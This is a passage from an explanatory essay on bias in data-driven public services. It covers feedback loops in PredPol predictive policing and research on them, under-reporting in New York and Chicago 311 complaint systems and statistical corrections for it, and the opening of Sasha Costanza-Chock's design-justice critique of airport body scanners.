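Oakland was not using PredPol at the time, though its mayor had repeatedly sought more than $150,000 to buy it. PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, objected that the tool did not predict drug crime. He said in Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that it looked at reports of crimes such as assault, robbery and car theft, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively in different neighbourhoods.

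Lum replied that she and Isaac had picked drug crime because it was the only offence for which they had something to compare with the police data. She said they had not meant to single out PredPol and were grateful that it had published its method. They argued that any police record reflects both crime and the attention police and residents give it, and that a model fitted to such records will reproduce that mixture. She added that the National Institute of Justice, a federal research agency, had just set a forecasting competition that included drug crime. In his dissertation, *Human in the Loop* (2018), Isaac later cited journalists who had obtained sales emails from 2012 and 2013 in which PredPol's lobbyist told San Francisco police that the company's predictions included drug crime.

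MacDonald's reply defends PredPol well against the charge that its customers were already doing what the simulation did. He also accepts the simulation's main premise, that some police records reflect enforcement more than crime. The remaining disagreement is over whether burglary and robbery records are much better.

### How a small difference runs away

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out mathematically why such a loop occurs. They imagined one officer who covers two districts, and represented the police records as an urn of balls, red for District A and black for District B. Each morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back, and goes to the district of that colour. If the officer discovers a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour to the urn.

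Suppose the two districts have the same amount of crime, but past patrols have left 6 red balls and 4 black ones. The officer has a 60 percent chance of going to A. If the officer finds a crime there, the urn holds 7 red balls out of 11, and the next day's chance of going to A rises to 64 percent. If the officer instead finds a crime in B, the chance falls to 55 percent. Weighted by their likelihood, the two outcomes average 60 percent, so the records have no tendency to return to an even split. The share of patrols each district gets in the long run depends on the starting balls and on luck in the early draws.

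If the crime rates differ, the result is worse. Write *n* for the number of balls of each colour and *λ* for the chance of discovering a crime on a visit. The probability that the next new ball is red is then

*n*<sub>A</sub>*λ*<sub>A</sub> / (*n*<sub>A</sub>*λ*<sub>A</sub> + *n*<sub>B</sub>*λ*<sub>B</sub>).

This formula has the same form as the pothole formula, except that *n* is the number of past records rather than the true number of potholes. That number grows fastest in the district that already has more records.

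Ensign and colleagues give the example of a crime rate of 10 percent in A and 11 percent in B. The table shows a simplified version, in which a department splits 100 patrols evenly in the first month, then divides the same number each month in proportion to the previous month's records.

| Month | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes recorded in A | Crimes recorded in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
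| 2 | 47.6 | 52.4 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 45.2 | 54.8 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| 13 | 24.2 | 75.8 | 2.4 | 8.3 |
| 25 | 9.2 | 90.8 | 0.9 | 10.0 |
| 37 | 3.1 | 96.9 | 0.3 | 10.7 |

In month 2 the department's split of patrols matches the split of crime, with 52.4 percent in B. But the department cannot know this, and B's extra patrols produce extra records, which bring more patrols. After three years hardly any officers patrol A. The original urn model shifts toward B much more slowly because it keeps every old ball, but Ensign and colleagues proved that it eventually sends the officer only to B.

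They also let residents report crimes, which adds balls to the urn whether or not an officer is there. This greatly reduces the error in the urn model. Using Lum and Isaac's data for the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents, they estimated 3.69 drug incidents a day in one and 2.82 in the other, so an accurate split would give the first area 56.7 percent of the patrols. With discovered crimes alone, it gets 100 percent. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, their formula gives it about 60 percent, which is slightly too high but not a runaway result. When they ran PredPol itself, the patrols still strayed from the right split even with many reported incidents.

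Their remedy is to discard some records of the crimes that officers discover. If the police spend 90 percent of their time in A, the department should discard 90 percent of these records from A and only 10 percent from B. In the simulations this brought both the urn and PredPol close to the right split, without any change to PredPol's own code. The method depends on the assumption that officers discover crimes, and residents report them, in proportion to how much crime there is.

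### Why victims' reports don't remove the bias

One reply from developers to this research, described by Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (2021), was that patrols are meant to prevent crime and may not lead to more arrests. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) reports a field experiment in Pittsburgh in which serious violent crime fell by 34 percent in temporary hot spots and 24 percent in long-standing ones, while officers made only four arrests in 20,000 patrols. If patrols mostly deter people, recorded crime in the patrolled areas should fall, and the feedback loop would tend to correct itself. But a similar experiment in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence that crime fell.

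The other reply was that the commercial systems relied on victims' reports, which don't depend on where officers are. Akpinar and colleagues tested this. They chose Bogotá, Colombia, because its chamber of commerce surveys roughly 10,000 residents on whether they have been victims of crime and whether they told the police, and publishes some of the answers by district. In the first half of 2014, the share of victims who reported the crime ranged from 13 to 33 percent across districts.

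The researchers used these rates to generate six years of artificial crimes, then deleted the ones that victims would not have reported. They trained a model much like PredPol's on the remaining crimes and used it to predict the 50 most dangerous square kilometres each day. Because they had generated the crimes, they knew which squares the model should have identified.

Usaquén had the highest victimisation rate in the city, at 18 percent, and the lowest reporting rate, at 13 percent. The model predicted only a fifth as many hot spots there as it should have. In Kennedy, where 13 percent of people were victims and 28 percent of victims went to the police, it predicted 26 percent too many. In Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15 percent of victims went to the police, a square needed 2.7 times as much real crime as one in Kennedy before the model would flag it. A much simpler model, which took a moving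 average of past crimes, made similar mistakes.

For the potholes, dividing each district's reports by its reporting rate gave the right answer. Akpinar and colleagues tried the same correction using the true reporting rates, and it gave most districts about the right number of hot spots, but often in the wrong squares. If two squares have eight crimes each, in a district where victims report a quarter of crimes, three reports might by chance come from one square and one from the other. Multiplying by four gives 12 and 4, even though both squares had eight crimes. To fix this, a city would need separate surveys in hundreds of tiny areas. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes a cheaper check, which compares an area's reporting profile with those of similar areas but doesn't estimate the number of unreported crimes.

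The Bogotá simulation does not include patrols, so it cannot test for feedback. It also cannot show which neighbourhoods would lose out in an American city. Akpinar and colleagues cite a study of assaults in which black victims of black offenders reported 44 percent of them, a higher share than for any other racial pairing of victim and offender. But Isaac cites other studies in which non-white victims were less likely to report, and one from Milwaukee, where minority neighbourhoods made about 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat Frank Jude. A model trained on victims' reports would send fewer patrols to a neighbourhood that had stopped calling. Some residents might welcome that, but burglary victims probably would not.

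### Where PredPol's real predictions fell

In 2021, the news organisation The Markup published an analysis of PredPol's actual predictions. A page on the Los Angeles police website linked to cloud storage that the company had left without a password. Reporters downloaded 7.8 million predictions for 70 jurisdictions, including some made for private security firms and one set that forecast oil theft in Venezuela. They analysed the 5.9 million predictions, from 2018 to 2021, for the 38 American cities and counties that had at least six months of data and confirmed dates of use.

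They then matched the predictions to census block groups, which usually have between 600 and 3,000 residents. In 20 of the 38 jurisdictions, most white residents lived in block groups that PredPol targeted less than the median block group, or not at all. The same was true of most black residents in only four jurisdictions, and of most Latino residents in seven. In 27 jurisdictions, the most-targeted block groups had a disproportionately large share of low-income households.

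A block group is much larger than a PredPol box, so a prediction in a mostly white block group might have landed on a street where few white people lived. The reporters checked this in 131 block groups whose populations had changed little since the 2010 census. In about two thirds of them, the predictions clustered on the blocks with the most black or Latino residents.

The Markup's figures show who lived where PredPol sent the police, but not whether the predictions were wrong, because there is no survey of burglary comparable to the one used for Oakland. PredPol said these neighbourhoods had the most victims. A 2018 study of Indianapolis, led by one of the company's founders, estimated that the algorithm would give Latino residents two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. The study also offered a modified algorithm that evened this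 out but was somewhat less accurate. PredPol's chief executive said the company did not adopt it because it would reduce protection for vulnerable neighbourhoods. The company hadn't told its police customers about the study. Whether it was right to reject the modified algorithm depends on whether residents experience a patrol as protection or as a burden.

The effects of the predictions are also unclear. The Markup filed more than 100 requests for police records, but most agencies provided none. In the 11 places that supplied arrest data, arrests in the predicted areas were about as common on days with a prediction as on days without one. This is some evidence against a strong feedback loop through arrests, but the reporters could rarely tell whether officers had gone to the predicted areas.

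### The Los Angeles trial

A randomised trial can test whether using the software changes whom the police arrest, which maps of predictions can't show. The Los Angeles Police Department ran such a trial in three of its divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, PredPol's algorithm chose 20 boxes on a division's map, and a police analyst separately chose 20. Officers received one of the two maps at random and didn't know whether the algorithm or the analyst had made it. The software used reported crimes to predict burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

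Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests*, compared arrests on the days police used the software with arrests on the other days. They found no significant difference in the proportions of black, Latino and white people arrested, either across the divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). On the software days, total arrests were about the same in two divisions and slightly lower in the third.

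When the software chose the boxes, arrests inside them roughly doubled. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the software picking boxes with more crime. Arrests per reported crime showed no statistically significant difference in North Hollywood and Southwest, and fell from 14.9 to 8.5 percent in Foothill. Their explanation is reasonable, although it again measures crime by reports, and people living in those boxes still had more arrests near them.

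PredPol's founders were among the researchers, but the random assignment of the maps makes it hard to dismiss the result for that reason. The comparison with the analysts' maps is a greater limitation. The analysts also used crime data, and if their maps sent officers to similar neighbourhoods, the two sets of arrests would look alike however biased both were. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether arrests in Los Angeles were fair to begin with, and that they have no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest. Because the two kinds of map alternated from day to day, the trial also couldn't show what happens when a department follows the software for years.

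Jabri studied the effect of a box compared with no box in an unnamed American jurisdiction of over a million people that used PredPol. In November 2019, the department added residential and commercial burglary to the crimes behind its daytime predictions, which changed the boxes. PredPol's system kept calculating the old set of boxes but did not send it to officers. This let Jabri compare boxes officers received with similar boxes they never saw.

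Serious property and violent crime fell by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes, compared with an average of 9.3, and did not seem to move to the surrounding streets. This is the best evidence here that the patrols did some good. But when Jabri included the surrounding boxes, arrests for serious violent crime fell among white people and not among black people, widening the gap between them. Jabri also found weaker evidence that arrests in traffic incidents rose disproportionately among black people. The jurisdiction kept no record of where patrol cars went, so Jabri could measure only the effect of sending officers a box, not the effect of a given amount of patrolling.

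The study also found that reports of gunfire roughly doubled in the boxes that officers received, perhaps because officers were there to hear it or because residents were more willing to call. Gunfire reports were one of PredPol's inputs in this jurisdiction, so these patrols added to the data that would bring more patrols. Burglaries and robberies were also inputs, but patrols reduced serious crimes of this kind. The feedback loop can therefore increase or reduce patrols, depending on which crimes go into the model.

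### Baltimore, where the bias sometimes ran the other way

Most of this research does not compare predictive software with hot spot mapping. Police departments were mapping hot spots long before PredPol, and a city that gives up the software will probably go back to doing so. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in Baltimore, whose police began using predictive tools around 2018, in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*.

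They simulated 300 days of patrols from January 2019, using the city's real crime records. They compared PredPol's model with two heat maps of past crimes, one based on the last month and one on a year or more. Each simulated officer had a 50 percent chance of detecting a crime in the same neighbourhood, so three officers together would detect 87.5 percent of crimes there. The detected crimes went into the next day's data. The eight scenarios varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the crimes in the data (all of them or only aggravated assaults) and whether residents reported any crimes.

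On average over the 300 days, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight scenarios. Its average gap between black and white neighbourhoods was also the smallest in five scenarios when measured by share of police, and in six when measured by police relative to crime. By the last day, however, the long-term heat map was the most accurate in six scenarios. The distribution of officers across neighbourhoods grew more unequal under PredPol in all eight scenarios, under the one-month map in six, and under the long-term map in three. PredPol's bias also grew fastest on most measures, though the gap in police share between black and white neighbourhoods usually grew fastest under the one-month map.

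Patrols shifted over time towards black neighbourhoods when PredPol used only aggravated assaults, but towards white ones in most scenarios when it used all crimes. With all crimes, the places it over-policed most often, relative to their share of crime, included the mostly white neighbourhoods of Mount Vernon and Canton. This is a counterexample to Benjamin's "always", at least for the direction of the shift, although black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most of the simulations.

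Semsar and colleagues had to treat the recorded crimes as all the crimes there were, and they applied a single reporting rate of 40 percent to every neighbourhood. These assumptions exclude the distortions that Lum and Isaac found in Oakland and Akpinar and colleagues modelled in Bogotá. If Baltimore's records already over-represent black neighbourhoods, a system that looks fair in this simulation could be unfair in reality. The simulated patrols also never deter anyone. The comparison between PredPol and the heat maps is more reliable than the measurements of bias, because all three models used the same flawed records.

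### Bans, cancelled contracts and what is left

PredPol lost customers for several reasons. Mic reported that Richmond, California, didn't renew its contract because its police found no evidence that the software worked. Police in Burbank stopped relying on it after a survey in which 75 percent of officers described their morale as low or extremely low, partly because of the new directives. Los Angeles stopped using it in spring 2020 after years of local opposition. According to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*, Santa Cruz, California, became the first American city to ban predictive policing in June 2020, and Oakland's council voted unanimously for a ban in January 2021.

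Predictive policing still has supporters elsewhere. In July 2026, the R Street Institute wrote that results had been mixed and that the technology raised legitimate questions about bias, transparency and civil liberties. It nevertheless saw promise in predicting where crime will occur, as an extension of hot spot policing, provided that police departments confirm that their tools work and add safeguards. A ban on predictive software doesn't necessarily stop a department from drawing hot spot maps by older methods, which also produced feedback loops in the Baltimore simulation.

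## Complaint hotlines in New York and Chicago

Akpinar and colleagues could estimate under-reporting in Bogotá because the city surveys residents about crime. Cities usually have no such survey for fallen branches, broken street lights and rats, and depend on residents to report them. More than a hundred North American cities take these reports through a 311 line or app, and New York's receives over 3 million a year.

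### From a phone call to a repair

When someone reports a cracked limb on a street tree in New York, the parks department decides whether and when to send an inspector. It gives priority to incidents that sound more hazardous, have more reports, or were reported earlier. The inspector rates the risk, and the rating influences how soon a crew comes. A department official told the city council that the department gets over 100,000 tree-related requests a year, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Parks Department's response to tree-related service requests and inspection process* (2025).

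A neighbourhood that is slow to report therefore waits longer, both because nobody comes until the first report and because an incident with few further reports stays low on the list.

### Few problems or few callers

As with the potholes, few reports of dangerous trees can mean few dangerous trees or few people who call. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, prove that a count of reported incidents can't separate these explanations. Suppose that Λ incidents occur per day, each lasts *T* days, and people report each one at an average rate of *λ* times per day. The number of incidents the city learns about per day is then

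Λ(1 − e<sup>−*λT*</sup>).

A city can receive the same number of reports from two neighbourhoods even if one has more than twice as many problems. If incidents last 10 days, the city will learn of about 0.87 a day from a neighbourhood where one occurs daily and people report it at a rate of 0.2 per day. It will learn of about as many from a neighbourhood where 2.2 occur daily and people report each at a rate of only 0.05 per day.

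In *Bias in smart city governance*, Kontokosta and Hong (2021) studied Kansas City, Missouri, where public works staff had graded the condition of 29,884 street segments. They used the grades as an independent measure of need and combined them with 311 reports and a survey of 21,046 residents. People in low-income and minority neighbourhoods were less likely to report bad streets and nuisances, even though their streets were worse and they were less satisfied with city services. The problems they did report tended to be more serious. Kontokosta and Hong suggest that people who are used to bad conditions may not think them worth reporting, and that some don't expect the city to respond.

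Street grades don't help with fallen trees, though, and a separate survey for every kind of problem would be expensive.

### What duplicate reports reveal

Liu and colleagues found a way to estimate reporting rates from the reports alone. When several people report the same fallen tree, cities often log the later reports as duplicates. The first report shows that the incident exists, so the researchers can count how many more reports arrive after it and how long they had to arrive. If the later reports come quickly, the first one probably came soon after the tree fell.

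Here are three invented incidents from one neighbourhood:

| Incident | Days from first report to inspection | Further reports in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Hanging limb | 10 | 3 |
| Dead tree | 6 | 0 |
| Split trunk | 14 | 3 |
| Total | 30 | 6 |

The estimated reporting rate is the total number of duplicates divided by the total observation time:

*λ* = 6 / 30 = 0.2 reports per day.

The expected delay between an incident and its first report is one over the rate, or 5 days. If three similar incidents in another neighbourhood drew 2 duplicate reports in 30 days, the rate there would be 1/15 per day and the expected delay 15 days. The number of incidents in each neighbourhood doesn't affect the comparison, because each extra incident adds both duplicates and observation time.

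The first report doesn't count towards the six, because every incident in the records has one by definition. The estimated rate also depends on when the observation period ends. Liu and colleagues end it at the inspection, at the work order or after 100 days, whichever comes first. In simulations with a true rate of 2, this method gave estimates of about 2.0, while mistakenly ending the period at the last report gave estimates between 8.6 and 9.0. Counting reported incidents gave estimates from 1.2 to 6.0, depending on how common the incidents were.

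Inspectors come sooner when there are more reports. The researchers prove that this doesn't invalidate the estimate, as long as the reporting rate affects the stopping time only through reports already received.

### What the method assumes

The calculation assumes that reports follow a Poisson process, arriving independently and at a steady average rate while the problem lasts. The unobserved wait for the first report should therefore be as long, on average, as the waits between later ones. In the New York data, the average gaps between successive reports of an incident were roughly equal, as the assumption requires.

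The method would fail if most duplicate reports came from the same person calling repeatedly. The parks department gave the researchers anonymised caller details so that they could remove repeat callers. The results barely changed when they also treated every anonymous caller after the first as a repeat. But the method isn't suited to private problems such as bed bugs in a flat, where the few people who could report are likely to talk to each other.

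The city also has to record which reports are duplicates. New York's parks department does this only for incidents it inspects, so the researchers had to discard the 37 percent of requests that led to no inspection. If the department tends to inspect incidents because they have many reports, the estimated rates will be too high. Chicago marks duplicates whether or not anyone has dealt with the problem.

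### Fast and slow neighbourhoods in New York

The New York data contain 223,416 requests about street trees made between June 2017 and June 2020. After removing uninspected requests, repeat callers and incomplete records, Liu and colleagues were left with 81,638 incidents. They fitted a regression in which the reporting rate depends on the type of problem, the inspector's risk score, the size and condition of the tree, and its location. People reported hazards about 3.3 times as fast as illegal damage to trees, which suggests that the method detects real differences in urgency.

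In this regression, the coefficients add up inside an exponential, so the difference between two coefficients gives a ratio of rates. Manhattan's coefficient is 0.438 and that of Queens is −0.249. For otherwise similar incidents, the ratio is

e<sup>0.438 − (−0.249)</sup> = e<sup>0.687</sup> ≈ 2.

People report an incident in Manhattan about twice as fast as a similar one in Queens. For a high-risk hazard involving a tree in poor condition, the estimated reporting delay is 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For a low-risk problem with roots, sewers or pavements, the estimates are 111 and 221 days.

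The paper's better-known figure, a threefold gap, comes from comparing smaller areas. The researchers fitted another model with a separate coefficient for each of more than 2,000 census tracts, and found that people in downtown Manhattan report about three times as fast as people in Queens. Borough figures differ less than those of the most extreme tracts because each borough's coefficient averages over fast and slow tracts. Manhattan includes both downtown and Harlem, and the researchers' map of reporting rates predicted from demographics shows much lower rates in Harlem.

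The twofold ratio is uncertain because it depends on the choice of model and data. Most incidents drew just one report, a larger share than a simple Poisson model predicts. Liu and colleagues therefore preferred a version in which some incidents, an estimated 66 percent, can never draw a second report, perhaps because an inspector has already marked the tree. Without this adjustment, Manhattan's coefficient is −0.081 and that of Queens is −0.112, which gives a ratio of only 1.03. With the adjustment, but using a longer run of public data from which they couldn't remove repeat callers, the ratio is about 3.2. They describe the results of these versions as similar, which is true for the types of incident but not for these two boroughs. The adjusted model better matches the large number of incidents with one report, though the simple model is better for the few incidents with many reports. The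 tract model makes the same adjustment, so its threefold gap may also be sensitive to it.

### Income, education and race

Liu and colleagues then replaced the locations with census data, testing one characteristic at a time. Reporting was faster in tracts with higher incomes, more college graduates and more white residents, and slower in tracts with more black residents. An increase of one standard deviation in the white share was associated with a reporting rate about 6 percent higher, compared with about 5 percent for income and about 4 percent for graduates. Population density had a larger association, at 8 percent, probably because more people walk past each tree.

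These differences are modest next to a threefold gap, so no single characteristic comes close to explaining it. The characteristics also overlap. When the researchers put income, race, education, age and renting into one model, income and the white share were still associated with faster reporting, but the education coefficient turned negative. The researchers make no causal claim about any of these characteristics.

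The researchers also analysed 949,352 requests to Chicago's transportation and water departments from March 2019 to July 2022, mostly about problems such as street lights, potholes and signs. One broken traffic light at a busy junction drew 162 reports. As in New York, people reported urgent problems faster, neighbourhoods differed substantially, and reporting was slower where more residents were black. But it was also slower in areas with higher incomes and more graduates, and the share of white residents made no difference when tested alone. The two datasets cover different problems, so the contrast with New York may not reflect a difference between the cities. Adjusting Chicago's figures on the assumption that poor neighbourhoods always under-report could make things worse.

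### A test with storms

Usually nobody knows when a tree fell, but after a storm the approximate time is known. Tropical Storm Isaias hit New York on 4 August 2020, and the parks department received 15,266 requests that day, compared with about 200 on a usual day. Liu and colleagues treated noon as the time of the damage and measured the delay until each first report over the next ten days. They compared these delays with the predictions of their tract model, fitted to data from before the storm.

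When the researchers sorted the incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay, the groups' average predicted and actual delays had a correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be perfect. For single incidents, the correlation was 0.20. A lower figure is expected there because, even when the average rate is known, it is largely luck whether somebody calls in an hour or a week. After Tropical Storm Ida in 2021, the correlations were 0.66 for groups and 0.13 for single incidents. The researchers also predicted the time between first and second reports, which is directly observable, and got a group correlation of 0.93.

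The estimates therefore look accurate enough for planning across many incidents, but not for determining when a particular tree fell. The storm test also omits damage that nobody ever reported, and people may behave differently after a storm, when the city is asking them to report damage.

### What the parks department did with the results

The team, which included Uma Bhandaram, who worked at the parks department, used the estimates to break down the time between a tree becoming dangerous and a crew dealing with it. For the highest-risk incidents, this time was about 2 days in Manhattan and 14 in Queens. In the Bronx, people reported them fairly quickly but the city was slow to resolve them, so a campaign to encourage more calls would not address the main problem there.

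Liu and colleagues proposed three changes. Inspectors could visit incidents in the order they probably occurred, rather than the order in which people reported them. The department could also put more staff in areas with long reporting delays, or inspect these areas without waiting for calls. Liu and colleagues write that the department was "actively considering" these options and that the estimates were informing its decisions, but they don't report any policy change it had adopted.

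In a follow-up paper, *Redesigning Service Level Agreements* (2024), Liu and Garg examined the response times the city publicly promises. The parks department promises to respond to illegal tree damage within 8 days and to hazards within 14, though it usually inspects hazards sooner. Liu and Garg used real requests and staffing levels to simulate different ways of dividing inspectors among the boroughs. Some divisions were fairer and more efficient than the current one, because long delays in one borough worsen the city's overall performance. Their fairness measure counts only the delay after a report arrives. To equalise the full wait, the city would have to add the estimated reporting delays, which Liu and Garg say is possible.

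### Combining reports with inspections

For some problems, New York has a second measure of need, because inspectors visit places on a schedule. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) combined 9.6 million 311 reports about 139 types of problem with about 1 million inspections from 2021 to 2023. The inspections covered only five types: streets, parks, rodents, food and consumer complaints. The researchers left out inspections prompted by residents' reports, since those would bring the reporting bias into the second measure. The rodent data didn't include the reason for each visit, so they kept only visits where inspectors had checked many buildings in the same tract in the same week.

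Suppose inspectors give the streets in two tracts the same poor rating, but people in one tract report street problems in 30 percent of weeks and people in the other in 10 percent. The difference must then come from something other than the condition of the streets as the inspectors rated it. The model applies this reasoning to the whole city. It estimates a rating *r* for each tract and type of problem, and gives the probability of a report in a given week as

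*P*(report) = *σ*(*αr* + *θX*),

where *X* describes the tract's residents and *σ* is a function that turns any number into a probability. The coefficient *α* captures how strongly people respond to bad conditions, and *θ* how reporting varies with income, education and so on. To estimate ratings, the researchers used a graph neural network, a machine-learning model in which each tract's estimate draws on its neighbours.

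They trained the model on 18 months of data and tested it on the next six. For the five inspected types, its estimated ratings had a correlation of 0.53 with the inspectors' actual ratings, compared with 0.10 for a model trained only on reports. But the reports-only model predicted future reports much better, with a correlation of 0.54 compared with 0.24. A city that tested the two models against its own complaint records would therefore choose the reports-only model, even though its estimates are less accurate about street conditions.

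Most of the improvement came from the inspections. When the researchers hid most of the ratings from the model, reports helped compensate for the missing ratings for rodents but added little for the other four types. The city has no ratings for the remaining 134 types, so the researchers assumed that people report those problems in the same way, on average, as the five inspected ones. This worked on partly artificial data that they had built to fit the assumption, but without real ratings for those types, they couldn't test it on real data.

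Balachandar and colleagues agree with the New York tree study on income, education and race. Among tracts with equally bad conditions, residents were more likely to report problems in those with higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents. Balachandar and colleagues found more reporting where residents were older, whereas the tree study found slightly less. Both findings could be right, since the studies cover different problems and measure reporting differently.

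### An equity target that inherits the bias

Under-reporting can also distort a city's measure of fairness. *Scaling the Queue* (Aldridge, Donat and colleagues, 2026) presents prototype software for sorting complaints to New York's Department of Buildings about boilers, cranes, heating and other matters. The software uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. The actions include sending an inspector at once, grouping a complaint with similar ones, and putting it off. Part of the score rewards equity, which the original design defined as escalating the same share of complaints from richer and poorer areas.

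In an invented example, two areas each have 50 dangerous boilers. Residents of the richer area complain about 40 of them and residents of the poorer area about 10. If the software escalates half of the complaints from each area, it gets a perfect equity score, even though it has escalated 20 dangerous boilers in the richer area and only 5 in the poorer one. Aldridge and colleagues point out that a target based on complaint volume misses this gap, and propose dividing escalations by the estimated number of incidents instead.

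That is the right idea, but their formula seems backwards. They say they are following Liu and colleagues, yet they estimate the reporting rate as one minus the share of complaints that are duplicates. If two areas each send 100 complaints, with 50 duplicates from the first and 10 from the second, the formula gives reporting rates of 0.5 and 0.9, and therefore estimates of 200 and 111 incidents. But many duplicates are a sign that people report readily, so this correction would direct extra attention to the area that needs it less.

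The paper reports that software with an equity reward came close to treating income groups equally but handled 4 to 7 percent fewer complaints. It describes the correction as part of the method in one place and as a priority for future work in another, so it is unclear whether the software came close to equal treatment per incident or only per complaint.

### Doing without requests

A city can also avoid the bias by not waiting for requests. Before 311 arrived in 1999, Chicago trimmed its trees area by area on a five-year cycle, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's 2019 *OIG Advisory Concerning DSS Inefficient Tree Trimming Operations*. The city then switched to trimming on request, mostly in the order requests came in. Crews spent more time driving and trimmed fewer trees.

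In early 2023 Chicago went back to trimming trees by area, partly because of disparities in who requested trimming, according to the city. Before the switch, majority-white wards on the North and Northwest Sides were prominent among the wards with the most requests. Afterwards, crews visited the most trees in one ward on the South Side and two on the West Side, according to the Illinois Answers Project. Hegarty reports in *More than triple the number of trees trimmed this year* that crews had trimmed 34,262 trees by the end of July, compared with 9,342 in the same period of 2022. The city also expanded the programme, so the new system may not account for all of the increase.

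The drawback is that Chicagoans can no longer request tree trimming through 311, and a full trimming cycle may take up to seven years, according to the 40th Ward's *Area Tree Trimming Begins April 18th!* (2023).

New York made a similar change to tree planting, according to Streetsblog's *Arboricide! City Quietly Axes Street Tree Requests* (2025). The parks department had a backlog of more than 42,000 planting requests, with waits of up to seven years. It stopped accepting requests and divided the city into 400 zones, each of which gets a full round of planting and other street improvements every nine years. It also planned to fill every viable spot by the end of 2027 in the neighbourhoods most vulnerable to heat. Its first deputy commissioner, Jennifer Greenfeld, told the city council that the old system was "really just serving communities who know how to request trees". Streetsblog doesn't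 connect the decision to the research by Liu and colleagues, though the reasoning is much the same.

Brad Vogel, a resident of the Gowanus neighbourhood in Brooklyn, had filed hundreds of requests. He saw the request line as a democratic tool because it let people ask for a tree without going through a council member. In April 2025 the department closed nearly two dozen of his requests, some of them from 2019. Council member Lincoln Restler said his constituents would scream at officials who told them to wait nine years. The old system favoured people like Vogel who kept asking, but he also knew where the empty tree pits were. Working by zone suits routine jobs better than emergencies such as a hanging limb, which can't wait nine years.

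### Correction without residents

Liu and colleagues argue on practical grounds for correcting the data first. How readily people report problems depends on factors such as their access to the system and their trust in government, which are hard to change. An agency can reorder its own inspections fairly easily, and residents of Queens don't have to attend a meeting or learn to use an app to get a faster inspection.

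But reordering helps only with incidents that somebody has reported. The department can infer from a low reporting rate that an area probably has dangerous trees it hasn't heard about, but it can't tell which trees they are. To find them, it needs inspectors on the street or more people willing to call. Kontokosta and Hong cite a study in Boston in which reporting rose significantly with advertising and outreach aimed at particular neighbourhoods. Aldridge and colleagues spoke to tenant groups in the South Bronx and Central Brooklyn, who said the city acknowledged their complaints and then did nothing they could see. A statistical correction they can't see gives these tenants no new reason to call.

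The correction also takes the city's priorities as given. Inspectors rate a tree mainly by how likely it is to fail and endanger the public, so a pavement lifted by roots will usually rank far below a cracked limb, though it may matter more to someone in a wheelchair who can't get past it. The duplicates show how quickly people report each problem, which may partly reflect how much they mind it, but not how residents would rank the problems or what they would want the city to do for people who can't easily report. The tenant groups did have some influence over priorities, since their views led Aldridge and colleagues to make keeping homes habitable and occupied one of the software's goals.

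Better estimates don't provide more inspectors either. The advocacy group New Yorkers for Parks reported in its *Testimony to NYC Council on Trees* that New York had more than 30,000 unresolved requests for tree care and too few forestry staff. When the number of crews is fixed, making the system fairer can mean that some people wait longer. Liu and colleagues calculated that if the city dealt with all of its highest-risk trees equally fast, Queens would get help about 2.5 times sooner, while Manhattan would wait about twice as long. Dividing inspectors better could reduce that trade-off, but the city would still have to decide how much of the extra wait to accept, and whom to ask before deciding.

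## Sasha Costanza-Chock's argument: from the airport body scanner to community-led design

Costanza-Chock argues that the people a system burdens most should lead its design, not just comment on it. The argument starts with an airport body scanner. In *Design Justice, A.I., and Escape from the Matrix of Domination*, Costanza-Chock (2018) describes going through security in Detroit in June 2017 as a nonbinary trans traveller. Trans people have a gender that differs from the sex recorded for them at birth, and nonbinary people are neither simply male nor simply female.

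### Two buttons and one body

At American airport checkpoints in 2017, a Transportation Security Administration (TSA) officer looked at each traveller and pressed a blue button for male or a pink one for female. A scanner imaged the body with millimetre waves, and software compared its shape with a statistical norm for the chosen sex. Any area that differed too much appeared as a yellow block on an outline of a body, and an officer then had to search the traveller by hand.

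A traveller could therefore avoid a search only if every part of their body fell within the accepted range for the button the officer pressed. The software flags Costanza-Chock's chest if the officer presses "male" and groin if the officer presses "female", as it did in Detroit. The search raised the same problem, because the rules called for a male or female officer to match the traveller. A male officer announced that he would do it, and Costanza-Chock had to state a preference in front of the queue, though the rules didn't allow the honest answer, "neither".

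The button, the body-shape data and the search rules were all built on the assumption that everyone is plainly male or female. The system could single out trans travellers even if every officer meant well, and fixing one part could leave the others unchanged.

One traveller's story can't show how often this happens, but screening officers later gave similar accounts to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In GAO's *Aviation Security* (2022), officers in all 12 discussion groups, at four airports, said the scanners often raised alarms on trans passengers, people with religious headwear or people with coarse hair. Some officers denied that this was discrimination. Lead officers at one airport said that anything that differs from the standard algorithm triggers an alarm, regardless of race or religion. That is a fair description of the machine,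 but Costanza-Chock objects to the standard that people chose for it.

### How screening has changed

Since June 2022, officers have been allowed to repeat a scan with the other button if the machine flags the chest or groin and the traveller discloses their gender. This helps a trans woman if the officer took her for a man and her body fits the female norm. It would not have helped Costanza-Chock, whom the software flags whichever button the officer presses.

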